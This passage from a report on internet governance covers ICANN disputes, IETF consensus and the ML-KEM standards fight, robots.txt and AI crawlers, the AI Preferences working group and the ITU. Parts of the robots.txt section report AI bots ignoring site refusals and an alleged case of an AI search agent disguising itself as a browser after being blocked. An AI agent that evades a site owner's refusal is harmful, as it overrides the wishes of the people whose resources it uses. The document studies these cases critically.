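The board maintained that the attorney general's letter did not alone determine the result. Outsiders cannot check this, because nobody published a vote count or a draft decision from before the letter. The board's other stated reasons would probably have justified a refusal, but it also listed the attorney general's threat of further action among its grounds and described its decision as a step to maintain the "stability and viability of ICANN as an entity". A board doesn't usually mention its own survival when it reviews a change of ownership, so the letter must at least have made approval much harder.

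### Ukraine and .ru

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby. Fedorov asked ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф and the old Soviet domain .su, to help revoke the security certificates of websites under them, and to shut down the root servers located in Russia. He argued that Russia was using these sites for propaganda and disinformation.

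Marby refused on 2 March, writing that ICANN had no power to impose sanctions and had to stay neutral. For country-code domains, ICANN mostly checks that a requested change comes from the people authorised to run the domain, and Ukraine was asking it to act against the wishes of the country concerned. Marby also pointed out that ICANN does not control the security certificates and that independent organizations run the root servers.

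Removing .ru would have cut off ordinary Russians along with the government, including people looking for news from abroad. It would also have signaled to every other state that its domain depended on ICANN's opinion of its conduct. A state that believed this would have had a strong reason to build a rival root, and if enough states had done so, ICANN would have lost its control point.

Nobody with legal power over ICANN made the same demand. The closest an American court had come was in a case brought by victims of terrorist attacks who held unpaid judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea. They asked US courts to order ICANN to hand over those states' domains. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in August 2016 because seizing the domains would harm other people who relied on them. It assumed, without deciding, that the law would otherwise allow a seizure. The US government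 had supported ICANN in the case. ICANN's neutrality therefore depends partly on the restraint of American courts and officials.

### Legal power against advice

| Dispute | What the government used | Legal power over ICANN or its contractors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| .xxx | A letter, backed by control of changes to the root zone | Yes, but it never blocked the domain | Approved after a delay of more than five years |
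| .amazon | GAC advice | No | Refused, then approved after a review |
| Whois | Privacy law | Yes, over registrars | ICANN changed its terms |
| .org | Charity law | Yes, over ICANN | Sale refused |
| .ru | A letter | No | Request refused within days |

Governments generally won when they had jurisdiction and did worse when they relied on advice. The exception was .xxx, where the United States had the strongest power of all and the applicant still got its domain. Gallagher wrote his letter a few months before a UN summit at which other governments planned to attack American control of the internet, and an open veto would have proved their point. California's attorney general avoided this problem because he applied a charity law that covers thousands of organizations and was not written for the internet. General laws may be easier to use against a global body than special powers over it, because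 using them looks less like a claim to run the world's infrastructure.

Government advice can also matter more than these disputes suggest. It delayed .amazon for years, and governments' views were decisive for .africa because ICANN's rules required applicants to have the support of African governments. If a body writes government consent into its own criteria, governments gain a veto that a review panel will uphold. Five prominent disputes are also a small sample, and in many other cases an applicant probably withdrew, or the board found a compromise, before anyone had to test who had the power to decide.

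The governments' requests may matter too. California asked ICANN to leave things as they were, while Ukraine asked it to remove something that millions of people already used. Institutions can refuse a change more easily than they can undo one, so California would have the advantage even if both governments had the same legal standing.

### Where to incorporate a body for AI agents

The government of the place where a body is incorporated has a power over it that no other government has, and founders can easily overlook this. Raustiala (2023), in *Multistakeholder Regulation and the Future of the Internet*, argues that Washington gave up its contract with ICANN to keep the internet away from multilateral bodies, and that it abdicated its authority instead of delegating it, since a government that delegates keeps final control. That is a fair description of the federal contract, but ICANN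 was still a California nonprofit, and four years after the contract ended a state official had a legal basis for telling its board what it must do.

The country where a governing body is incorporated also limits whom it can deal with. ICANN has to obey US sanctions, and in the rules for its 2012 round it warned applicants from sanctioned countries that it would need a US Treasury licence to serve them and had no obligation to seek one. An American nonprofit running a rulebook for agents would have the same difficulty with a developer in Iran, even though that developer's agents could book rooms in Lisbon as easily as anyone else's.

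Moving the body elsewhere would mostly replace one supervisor with another. Switzerland, a common choice for international organizations, has a federal authority that supervises foundations. A treaty organization can have legal immunity from its host country, but its member states would then control it. Founders can limit a supervisor's power by stating a narrow purpose in the charter. Becerra based his argument on ICANN's broad promise to serve the global public interest, and a narrower promise would have given him less to enforce.

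But a narrow charter has a drawback. The groups that used .org had no contractual say in its sale, and they got what they wanted partly because a public official could hold ICANN to its stated purpose. Non-principals will usually have no contract with the body that regulates AI agents, so a home government that can enforce that body's charter may be one of their few protections.

The Whois dispute suggests that the location of a governing body's contractors matters at least as much as the location of its headquarters. ICANN's terms would have failed in Bonn wherever ICANN was based, because EPAG was in Germany and had to obey European law. The largest developers of AI agents are in the United States and China, and their customers are everywhere. An agent rulebook might require each provider to publish the name of the person behind every booking, so that a hotel could find out who had reserved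 five rooms. A European provider could refuse, as EPAG did, and the courts would probably support it wherever the body had its offices. A rule that disclosed the name only to the affected hotel, on a justified request, would have a much better chance in court and would be closer to what European law now requires of registrars.

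## The IETF: internet standards by rough consensus

The IETF has no contracts with the companies that use its standards and keeps no list of approved companies. It publishes the standards free of charge, and anyone may ignore them. Almost everything on the internet still uses them, especially TCP and IP, the two protocols that carry data from one computer to another.

### How TCP/IP beat the official standard

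In the 1980s many governments expected a rival set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), to prevail over the internet's. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the committee that later became the ITU's standards arm were designing OSI. The European Community, the national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC backed it, and from 1990 the US government told its agencies to buy OSI products.

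By then TCP/IP had a long head start. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, switched off its old protocol on 1 January 1983 and kept only TCP/IP, which then spread through the universities. The OSI committees tried to write complete specifications before anyone had built them. National delegations with competing interests made those specifications so complex that manufacturers struggled to build products that worked together. By the early 1990s many of the committees were doing their work by email over TCP/IP. The web then brought in so many users that nobody could displace TCP/IP, and the US and European mandates faded. A few pieces of OSI survive, including the format of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity.

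The Defense Department paid for TCP/IP and ordered the 1983 switch to it on a network the department controlled, so the OSI story is weak evidence for the victory of volunteers over governments that engineers like to describe. It is better evidence that a mandate can't easily overcome a coordination rule people already follow, because an agency that obeyed the US mandate to use OSI got a network with few other people on it.

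The IETF grew out of a group of ARPANET engineers in 1986 and soon let anyone join. Dave Clark, one of those engineers, summed up its attitude in 1992: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code."

### From draft to RFC

An engineer with an idea for a protocol takes it through five steps:

1. She posts an Internet-Draft under her own name. Nobody has to approve it, and it expires after six months unless she posts a new version.
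2. She asks a working group to adopt the draft. A working group is a mailing list with a charter and one or more chairs. If the chairs find enough support, they declare the draft adopted, and from then on the group controls the text, though she usually goes on editing it.
3. When the draft looks finished, the chairs announce a working group last call, typically two weeks in which anyone on the list can raise remaining objections.
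4. The chairs send the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), about 15 people who manage the different areas of the IETF's work. One of these area directors reviews it, the IESG opens a last call to the whole IETF, and specialists look for problems such as security holes. The directors then ballot. A single director can hold the draft by entering a "discuss", which stays in place until someone resolves the problem.
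5. The RFC Editor corrects the language, assigns a number and publishes the draft as an RFC. The text never changes after that, so a correction needs a new RFC.

For one recent encryption standard, the last two steps, IESG approval and publication, took nine months. The working group asked for publication in November 2025, the IESG approved the text on 11 February 2026 (IETF, *Protocol Action*, 2026), and the RFC came out in August.

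Some RFCs are purely informational. Those on the standards track have two levels. The lower one, Proposed Standard, does not require working software, although authors usually have some. The higher one, Internet Standard, requires wide use and at least two independent implementations that work together. Many protocols in daily use have never moved beyond Proposed Standard.

### Why engineers hum

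The IETF has participants but no members, so a vote would have no electorate. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), adds that voting invites people to recruit supporters and ignore minorities. Instead of counting support, he wants chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why. The group then either changes the proposal or explains why the problem doesn't justify a change. Once it has dealt with every objection this way, it has rough consensus, even if some objectors remain unhappy.

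Suppose that 100 people support a protocol and five object that it will congest the network because it cannot slow down when traffic is heavy. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus, no matter how many more people voice support.

A small group can also have rough consensus against a much larger one. Suppose one engineer wants the group to use his own, more elegant algorithm, and five experts reply that the existing one is well understood, widely used and works on his hardware. He gets 100 people to write in on his side, many of them colleagues from sales and marketing. The chair asks each of them for new information, and nobody has any. The five experts then have rough consensus despite the hundred objections. Resnick admits that this is his most controversial claim.

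At a meeting, a chair who wants to gauge opinion may ask people to hum for one option and then for the other. A show of hands would suggest that the option with more votes wins, whereas a hum only helps the chair decide where to start, for instance with the objections to the more popular option. Final decisions are supposed to be made on the mailing list.

The chair has to judge whether an answer was good enough. Resnick wrote his document partly because chairs had begun counting heads instead. Some of his colleagues thought he was changing the rules. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that his draft made "fundamental enhancements" to IETF practice while claiming to clarify it. Under the older guidelines, a group's "dominant view" should prevail, 51 percent agreement is too little for rough consensus, and 99 percent is more than enough. RFC 7282 did not replace those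 guidelines, so a chair who counts heads can still cite them.

### Appeals and the people who hear them

Anyone who disagrees with a chair's decision can appeal first to the chair, then to the area director, then to the IESG, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which looks after the internet's overall technical design. The Internet Society's trustees will hear a further appeal only if the person appealing claims that the procedures themselves are inadequate. Appeals take time but are free, whereas an independent review of ICANN can cost millions. However, IETF officials hear complaints about one another, while ICANN's reviewers come from outside the organization.

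A nominating committee chooses the members of the IESG and the IAB. Its ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers, who can qualify by attending three of the last five meetings. The committee's chair publishes a numbered list of the volunteers and names a future source of random numbers, such as a lottery. When the results come out, a published formula uses them to select the ten members, and anyone can repeat the calculation. No more than two of the ten may have the same employer, so a company gains little by sending many volunteers.

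Twenty eligible participants can also petition to remove a leader. A recall committee, drawn in the same way, then investigates and can remove the leader by a three-quarters vote.

The draw makes it hard to capture the leadership, but it has no effect on the working groups that write the standards. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study finding that the most influential 10 percent of contributors wrote 32 to 42 percent of drafts between 2010 and 2019. This is weak evidence of control, because a few people do much of the work in most volunteer projects, and a draft's author can still lose the argument.

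Money is probably a better guide to influence at the IETF than the formal rule that everyone speaks only for themselves. Companies can pay people to work on standards full time, and staff from a handful of companies have proposed many of the main protocols. Critics also describe a confrontational culture that puts off nonprofits. The hotel owner in Lisbon could join a working group for free, but she would have to follow hundreds of messages and argue with people who are paid to do so.

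### Wiretaps and mass surveillance

Governments have no seats at the IETF, so a state that wants a protocol to do something has to persuade engineers. In 1999 a group working on internet telephony asked whether its protocols should support wiretapping, as a 1994 US law required phone companies to do. After a long argument, the IAB and the IESG announced in RFC 2804, published in May 2000, that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when it wrote standards. They reasoned that national laws differ too much for a global standard to satisfy them, and that the extra complexity would make protocols less secure.

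RFC 2804 kept wiretapping functions out of the protocols that every country shares, but it could not prevent wiretapping. The European standards institute ETSI wrote interception standards for governments that wanted them. Cisco published its own interception design as an informational RFC in 2004, consistent with RFC 2804's advice that such methods be open to inspection. In 2005 US regulators extended the 1994 law to broadband providers and many internet phone services. These companies had equipment and customers in the United States, so the regulators didn't need the IETF's agreement, just as European privacy law did not need ICANN's.

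RFC 7258 followed in 2014, after newspapers reported on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ. It classed pervasive monitoring as an attack, regardless of who does it or why, and committed the IETF to designing protocols that make it harder. Protocol authors have to be ready to explain how they considered pervasive monitoring. The effect is clearest in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Its 2018 version dropped an old method that let anyone who obtained a server's private key decrypt traffic they had recorded earlier. Some banks and network operators relied on that method to inspect their own traffic and asked for a substitute. The working group refused, and ETSI published one instead.

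Website owners don't have to follow an RFC, however. The IETF published a standard for encrypted web pages in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use encryption by default. Bucknall and colleagues credit the later spread of encryption to free certificates, browser warnings and a US government order that covered all federal websites. This encryption also doesn't protect data once it reaches a company, because a government can order the company to hand it over.

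### The dispute over ML-KEM

Governments can also influence a standard as customers. The NSA sets encryption rules for much of what the US military buys, and its preferences led to a dispute that ran from April 2025 until well into 2026.

A TLS connection starts with the two computers agreeing on a secret key. They have long used elliptic-curve cryptography for this, but a large quantum computer could break it, so an eavesdropper could record traffic now and decrypt it later if one is built. ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in August 2024, should resist quantum computers. The usual approach is a hybrid of the two, so that an attacker has to break both. In March 2024 Deirdre Connolly posted a draft for using ML-KEM alone.

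Its most persistent opponent has been the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein. In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026), he cites SIKE, another algorithm meant to resist quantum computers. An experiment in 2019 used it on tens of millions of real connections. Researchers broke it in 2022, and a later attack took 11 seconds. The users' data stayed safe because the experiment had kept elliptic-curve cryptography as a second layer.

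Bernstein also accuses the NSA of trying to buy the IETF's endorsement for weakened encryption. He has good evidence that the agency wanted standalone ML-KEM. He quotes an NSA official asking for products that support it, and a Cisco employee saying that Cisco would build it because that was what customers would buy. The agency's record makes suspicion reasonable, because newspapers reported in 2013 that it was spending about a quarter of a billion dollars a year to make commercial products exploitable. But this evidence doesn't show that the NSA knows of a weakness in ML-KEM.

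Paul Wouters, the responsible area director, defended the draft in a message to the IETF working group on 1 November 2025. He argued that many buyers have to follow NIST's standards, that software already supported the method, and that an RFC could at least carry warnings. He found it odd that people urged everyone to adopt new algorithms at once while arguing that the algorithms might be fundamentally flawed. This is a weak reply to Bernstein, because a hybrid is a sensible response to both the urgency and the possible flaws.

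Stephen Farrell, a co-author of RFC 7258, had a different objection. He asked on what grounds the group could turn down other countries' algorithms if it adopted an American standard. Wouters answered that ML-KEM had come out of an open international competition and set no precedent. His message did not mention Bernstein's further argument that the draft violated RFC 7258.

The working group went through an adoption call and three last calls:

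| Call | For | Against | Chairs' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, April 2025 | 22 (Bernstein's count) or 23 (Wouters's) | 7 (Bernstein) or 6 (Wouters) | Adopt |
| Last call, November 2025 | The largest group; no figures | A "small, but vocal" group opposed any publication; others wanted changes | No consensus |
| Last call, February 2026 | 21 (Bernstein) | 22 (Bernstein) | Revise the draft and ask again |
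| Last call, June and July 2026 | "Roughly 7/10" of established participants and experts (chairs) | No figure | Publish |

Bernstein's and Wouters's counts of who supported adoption differed on only two people. Wouters counted Connolly herself as a supporter, and he listed one man as ambivalent whom Bernstein counted as an opponent. On either count, about three-quarters were in favor. Bernstein thinks consensus means that nearly everyone agrees. The older guidelines treat 51 percent as too few and 99 percent as more than enough, which leaves three-quarters undecided. By Resnick's test the proportion is irrelevant, and the chairs should have explained how the group had answered each objection. Bernstein complains that they announced the result without justifying it. Wouters's message went through the objections one by one, but it came more than six months later.

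Bernstein complained to the chairs in April 2025 and to the area directors in June, when Wouters declined to consider the substance of the complaint. In August he appealed to the IESG. It replied on 1 October, in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), that it had found no process failures by the directors, and it did not rule on the adoption itself. The IESG also issued detailed requirements for appeals that day, and Wouters soon rejected a revised complaint for not meeting them.

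After a further appeal, the IESG decided on 31 October that one question deserved an answer, namely whether the chairs had properly found rough consensus. It blamed Bernstein for never asking this concisely and gave the question to Wouters, who agreed with the chairs the next day. Wouters had stayed out of the IESG's handling of these appeals, but he gave the first official answer on the merits, which by Bernstein's account he had refused three times to consider.

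By the June 2026 last call, the chairs could offer the objectors two changes. The group had agreed to mark the hybrid as recommended in the public registry of TLS methods and to ban the reuse of keys across connections. Standards bodies for mobile networks and Wi-Fi had also asked for a stable document to refer to. In *WG Last Call*, Joseph Salowey (2026), one of the chairs, asked whether the group should publish the draft or drop it. He also asked people to state their position without further discussion, since most arguments had come up several times. After 15 months this was understandable, but it resembled the kind of vote that Resnick had warned against.

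Salowey declared rough consensus on 19 July. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that a European Commission official asked how the chairs had weighed the responses, and that Salowey declined to release further analysis. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks publication was defensible but faults the chairs for giving a fraction that nobody can check. His criticism seems fair, because the chairs needed a fraction only if it decided the matter rather than the quality of the answers, and in that case people needed to know who was in the group.

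The IAB denied Bernstein's latest appeal on 30 June. By October 2026 the draft had passed the IESG and was waiting for the RFC Editor. The latest text, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), will be an informational RFC, not a standard. The registry will mark the method "N", meaning that the IETF has not stated whether it is suitable, while the hybrid has a "Y".

The opponents could not stop the document, but they probably delayed it by a year or more and got clearer signals that the hybrid is the better default. One earlier critic said the revisions had resolved his technical objections. Others still worry that buyers will treat any RFC as an IETF endorsement and never check the registry.

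### What running code can test

Testing did help with one part of the dispute, the size of the first message. The recommended hybrid puts 1,216 bytes of key data in that message, which often makes it too large for a single packet, and some older network equipment drops connections that begin with more than one packet. Engineers can measure how often this happens. The smallest version of ML-KEM needs only 800 bytes, and a hybrid using it would need just 832, so the extra size comes almost entirely from the larger version of ML-KEM rather than from the elliptic curve.

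The main objection was that someone may break ML-KEM in the future, and no experiment could settle that. SIKE had worked on tens of millions of connections without any sign that it would fail. Wouters attributed the remaining disagreement to personal opinions about risk and trust, and he was largely right. Rough consensus works well when an objection has a factual answer, as with the congested network. But when people accept the same facts and disagree about how much risk to take, the group can't answer the minority's objection, and the chair has to judge how many people are on each side.

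IETF participants discussed standards for AI agents during 2026, and running code would be useful for testing the message formats. A developer and a hotel chain could quickly check that a request to hold a room arrives correctly and that the hold expires on time. The same test would not show whether an agent will hold only one room when holding five would serve its user better. An agent that behaved well in a trial might also behave differently a few months later, because developers often update the underlying models.

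The IETF could write a limit on room holds into an RFC after its working groups had answered every objection. A developer who ignored the limit would still lose nothing, because his agent's messages would be in the right format and hotels would accept them. Website owners have the same problem with robots.txt, a file they use to ask automated programs to stay away from certain pages.

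## Robots.txt: a voluntary rule for automated programs

Website owners have used robots.txt since 1994 to protect their sites from other people's software, much as a limit on room holds would protect hotels. The IETF made the file's format a standard in 2022, but compliance is voluntary, as it is with any other IETF standard.

### Four lines of text

The hotel in Lisbon could place this file at the top level of its website:

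```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/
```

Each "User-agent" line names a program, and the "Disallow" line below it gives the beginning of the addresses that the program should avoid. Every address on the site begins with a slash, so under the first two lines ExampleBot should avoid the whole site. The asterisk covers all programs that the file does not name. They may open anything except the pages under /booking/.

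A crawler, a program that browses websites automatically, is supposed to download this file first and look for its own name. If the site has no robots.txt, the crawler may open everything, but if the server breaks down, it has to treat everything as off limits. When two lines conflict, the one with the longer path applies. The hotel could therefore add "Allow: /booking/prices" to the last group and reopen that part of the site.

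Martijn Koster had the idea for robots.txt when crawlers were overwhelming his website, as Gary Illyes of Google recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Other website owners helped develop it, search engines adopted it, and it worked as an informal convention for more than 20 years. The IETF published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022. Koster and Illyes wrote the RFC with two others, so both a website owner and a major crawler operator contributed to it.

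Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022) write in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The RFC uses the word "MUST" for some requirements, such as following the rules in a file the crawler has downloaded, but in an RFC this word only defines what counts as conforming to the standard, and the IETF does not test crawlers. Koster and colleagues advise site owners who want to keep people out to use a security measure such as a password, since listing a private page in robots.txt shows everyone where to find it.

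A crawler's operator also chooses its name, so an operator who wants to avoid the first two lines of the hotel's file can give the crawler a different one.

Search engines had good reasons to obey anyway. They wanted pages, the owners wanted visitors, and an engine that annoyed the owners risked losing access. AI has weakened this exchange. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, users clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when it showed none. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and Google may show them mostly for questions that need no click. Still, an owner who depends on advertising now has less reason to welcome crawlers, and an AI company has more to gain from crawling pages whose owners refuse, so the rule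 has become more of a constraint.

Many websites now use robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers. Studies reviewed in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that 48 percent of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023, and that 10.6 percent of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot, which collects OpenAI's training data. Some of these blocks come from the software used to build the site rather than a decision by its owner.

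### What the server logs show

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large controlled test of whether bots obey robots.txt. The researchers collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 Duke University websites in February and March 2025 and analysed 130 bots that identified themselves by name. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each.

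Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Those that gather data for search optimisation companies complied the most, and search engine crawlers were among the least compliant. AI assistants and collectors of training data fell in between. Crawlers for AI search products rarely downloaded the robots.txt file.

The experiment covered only one site, and each version ran in different weeks, so other changes in a bot's behaviour could account for part of the result. Some of the violations also came from impostors using the name of a compliant bot. A log entry with the name "GPTBot" is therefore weak evidence against OpenAI unless the site's owner checks where the request came from.

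Kim and colleagues describe a smaller study with a more encouraging result. Seven AI bots visited the test site, and the six whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt did so. ByteDance had made no such promise, and its bot, Bytespider, ignored the file. The two studies are compatible, because large companies with reputations to protect may keep a public promise while many others never make one.

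Commercial data suggest that bots' compliance with robots.txt got worse. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging bots, reported that AI bots ignored it in about 3 percent of requests in late 2024 and about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits when publishers worry about this, and most of its customers are publishers that already want to keep bots out, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

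### A page fetched for one user

These figures mix two activities. GPTBot gathers pages that OpenAI may use to train models. Another OpenAI program, ChatGPT-User, opens pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. In the Duke logs, ChatGPT-User made 3,029 visits, compared with 1,225 by GPTBot, and downloaded almost four times as much data. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites data from one large network, where user-triggered crawling grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

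Companies disagree about whether programs that fetch a page at a user's request have to obey robots.txt. Google says in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file because a person requested the page. OpenAI has said since late 2025 that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User. Anthropic says that its equivalent, Claude-User, follows them.

The first argument for an exemption is that the traveller in Osaka could open the hotel's page herself in a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt first. A blind traveller may depend on software to read the page to her. RFC 9309 is also aimed at programs like search engine crawlers, which follow one link after another through a whole site.

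But the RFC defines crawlers as "automated clients", which fits agents too, and an agent's visit does less for the hotel than a browser's. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) points out that an AI search agent gives its user an answer instead of the page, so neither the user nor the publisher can see what the system changed. It also notes that these systems reuse a processed page across accounts. This reuse is the biggest problem for the comparison with browsers, because a copy used to answer other people's questions no longer serves only one person's visit.

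The comparison works best when the user gives the agent a particular address. It works much less well for the Lisbon booking, where the traveller asked for a room and the agent chose which hotels' sites to open. An agent that compares forty hotels behaves much like a crawler, even though one person started it.

This disagreement became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, reported a test of the AI search company Perplexity. Cloudflare had set up new domains whose robots.txt refused all bots, but Perplexity still gave detailed answers about them. Cloudflare also reported that when it blocked Perplexity's named crawlers, requests arrived from a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an assistant acting on a user's request is not a crawler, and that Cloudflare had attributed other companies' traffic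 to it. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cloudflare sells bot blocking and Perplexity sells answers. But Perplexity's argument about users would not justify disguising its requests, if it did so.

### The IETF tries to write a better vocabulary

On 30 October 2025 Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, who chair the IETF's AI Preferences working group, explained why the group had failed to finish on time in a post on the IETF's site, *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). They wrote that several participants had raised fundamental objections during the last call in September, mainly that AI is a technique and not a purpose. On this view, asking a search engine not to use AI on a page is like asking it not to use the programming language Python. Search engines use AI at many stages, so an owner who refused all AI might disappear from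 search results.

The IETF had chartered the group on 7 January 2025 to fix a weakness of robots.txt, which sorts programs by name. A site owner has to know every bot's name, and cannot refuse one use of a page while allowing another if the same bot serves both. According to the charter on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, the group was to produce a vocabulary of uses, a way to attach preferences to web pages, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. The hotel could then publish "train-ai=n, search=y" to refuse training and allow search. The charter excluded technical enforcement, authenticating crawlers and auditing AI training.

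Both standards were due in August 2025. In June the chairs wrote, in the IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025), that they were optimistic about meeting the date or slipping only slightly. On 23 September the area director moved both deadlines to August 2026. The uses that an owner could allow or refuse kept changing:

| Date | Uses in the proposed vocabulary |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Training generative AI, training other AI, search, use by an AI system when it answers |
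| October 2025 | Training foundation models (large general-purpose models), AI output, search |
| December 2025 | Training foundation models, search |
| September 2026 | Training generative AI, AI use, search |

The hardest question was whether owners should have a say over how AI systems use their pages to answer questions. The group removed the category for this use by December and later restored it in another form. At an April 2026 meeting, supporters argued that AI answers were replacing visits from search engines and could damage a publisher's reputation, for instance by combining several recipes into one that nobody had tested. An opponent replied that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. Both positions appear in the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026).

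The group also argued about exceptions. The December draft, by Keller and Thomson (2025), listed people and institutions that might be justified in ignoring a preference, such as readers with disabilities, archives and researchers. In April, one participant wanted to keep such a list to reassure cautious libraries and universities, while another objected that the group had no mandate to make policy on access to the internet. The latest draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), drops the list and lets whoever receives a preference decide whether to follow it.

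In-person votes did not settle much either. In April, participants in a poll strongly preferred a definition of training that covered AI models in general, because a company could train a model for some other purpose and later use it to generate text. But the September draft covers only generative models.

The September draft also reopens the dispute over user requests. Its "AI use" category covers pages fed into a generative model unless the user provided them directly, and the editors leave open whether giving a page's address counts as providing it. If it does, a hotel site owner's refusal would not apply when a traveller pastes in the site's address, but would still apply when an agent finds the hotel by itself. Participants began debating three such scenarios on the mailing list on 31 August, and in October one participant was still asking why the group protected this use at all.

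By early November 2026 the August deadlines had passed and the group had no consensus on the vocabulary. The draft for attaching preferences to web pages had expired by July. The chairs were asking members about another meeting in February 2027. EDRLab, an e-book technology organisation that took part, praised the chairs but said that most participants were Americans with web backgrounds, and that joining remotely is hard for non-native English speakers.

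As with ML-KEM, no experiment could settle the main dispute, which was about who should profit from a page. A finished standard would also be harder to police than robots.txt, because the hotel's server records show which pages a program opens but not what a company does with a copy afterwards.

### How the file acquired legal force

European law has done more than the IETF to make robots.txt binding. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation generally has to be machine-readable. The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

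In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as specified in RFC 9309. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance some other way. From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

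The commitment covers crawling for training data, so it does not settle whether an agent must obey the file when it opens a page for a user. It also covers later versions of the protocol that the IETF shows to be workable. This probably made it harder for the AI Preferences group to reach consensus, because a definition a company accepts there could later become part of its obligations in Europe.

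Enforcement also depends on information that owners lack. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that refusals will stay hard to enforce while developers control how refusals are implemented, unless the law also requires transparency. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but it need not list every site, and a small hotel's site would probably not appear.

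Courts have given the file mixed support:

- In October 2024 an Amsterdam court considered publishers whose robots.txt refused only certain named AI bots. It held that this did not reserve their rights against a company whose bots the file did not name.
- In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally circumvented its robots.txt. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn.
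- The same month, a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer who relied on a prohibition in a website's ordinary terms of use, because he had not shown that machines could read it in 2021.

The Hamburg ruling gives European owners a reason to use robots.txt, and the Amsterdam ruling gives them a reason to refuse all bots and then list exceptions. RFC 9309 describes the file as a request, and the American judge agreed.

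In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its browser agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had permitted this access, but Amazon had not. The appeals court soon suspended the order. If the judge's reasoning is upheld, a site's refusal will bind an agent even when its user has a right to be there, at least behind a login.

### Blocking by network companies

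Site owners can also block crawlers instead of relying on them to obey robots.txt. In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, and by its own account about a fifth of all websites use its network. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that one large network now also blocks bots it classifies as agents, by default, on pages with advertising on new domains. Such a company is close to being a control point, because a crawler it blocks loses access to a large part of the web at once.

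The company that sets the default also decides for the many site owners who never change it. Nobody elected Cloudflare or negotiated its definition of an agent, and the default may block agents that a site's customers want to use.

A website can easily block a crawler that gives its true name, but one that poses as a browser may get through, so refusing every declared bot gives operators a reason to disguise theirs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research showing that websites can recognise browsing agents by their behaviour, but that tests designed to stop bots do not reliably keep them out. Even if the hotel could recognise every agent, it could turn them all away but could not distinguish an agent that will hold one room from one that will hold five, because both send it the same request.

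## The ITU and the UN: rules agreed between governments

Governments can bind one another by treaty, which neither the IETF nor a website owner can do. On technical matters, they have done this longest through the ITU, which twenty states founded in Paris in 1865. At the time, clerks at many borders still wrote out each telegram and handed it to the neighbouring country's telegraph office. The ITU became a UN agency after the Second World War and now has 194 member states.

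The ITU produces three kinds of rule:

| Instrument | Legal force | Who decides | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Regulations | Treaty | Member states, at a conference every three or four years | Radio frequencies and satellite orbits |
| International Telecommunication Regulations | Treaty | Member states, at conferences in 1988 and 2012 | Telephone and other traffic between countries |
| Recommendations | Voluntary | Member states and, for most technical texts, member companies | Technical standards, such as the format of telephone numbers |

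Recommendations are voluntary, like the IETF's RFCs, and people follow them for similar reasons. A telephone company that ignored the standard for international numbers would cut its customers off from everyone else. Companies can join the ITU's standards work but, unlike IETF participants, must pay an annual fee. A routine technical text goes online for comment for about four weeks and takes effect if nobody raises a serious objection. A text that involves regulation or policy goes to the member states, and any one of them can stop it by objecting at the final meeting. National regulators sometimes write a Recommendation into law, which makes it compulsory in their country.

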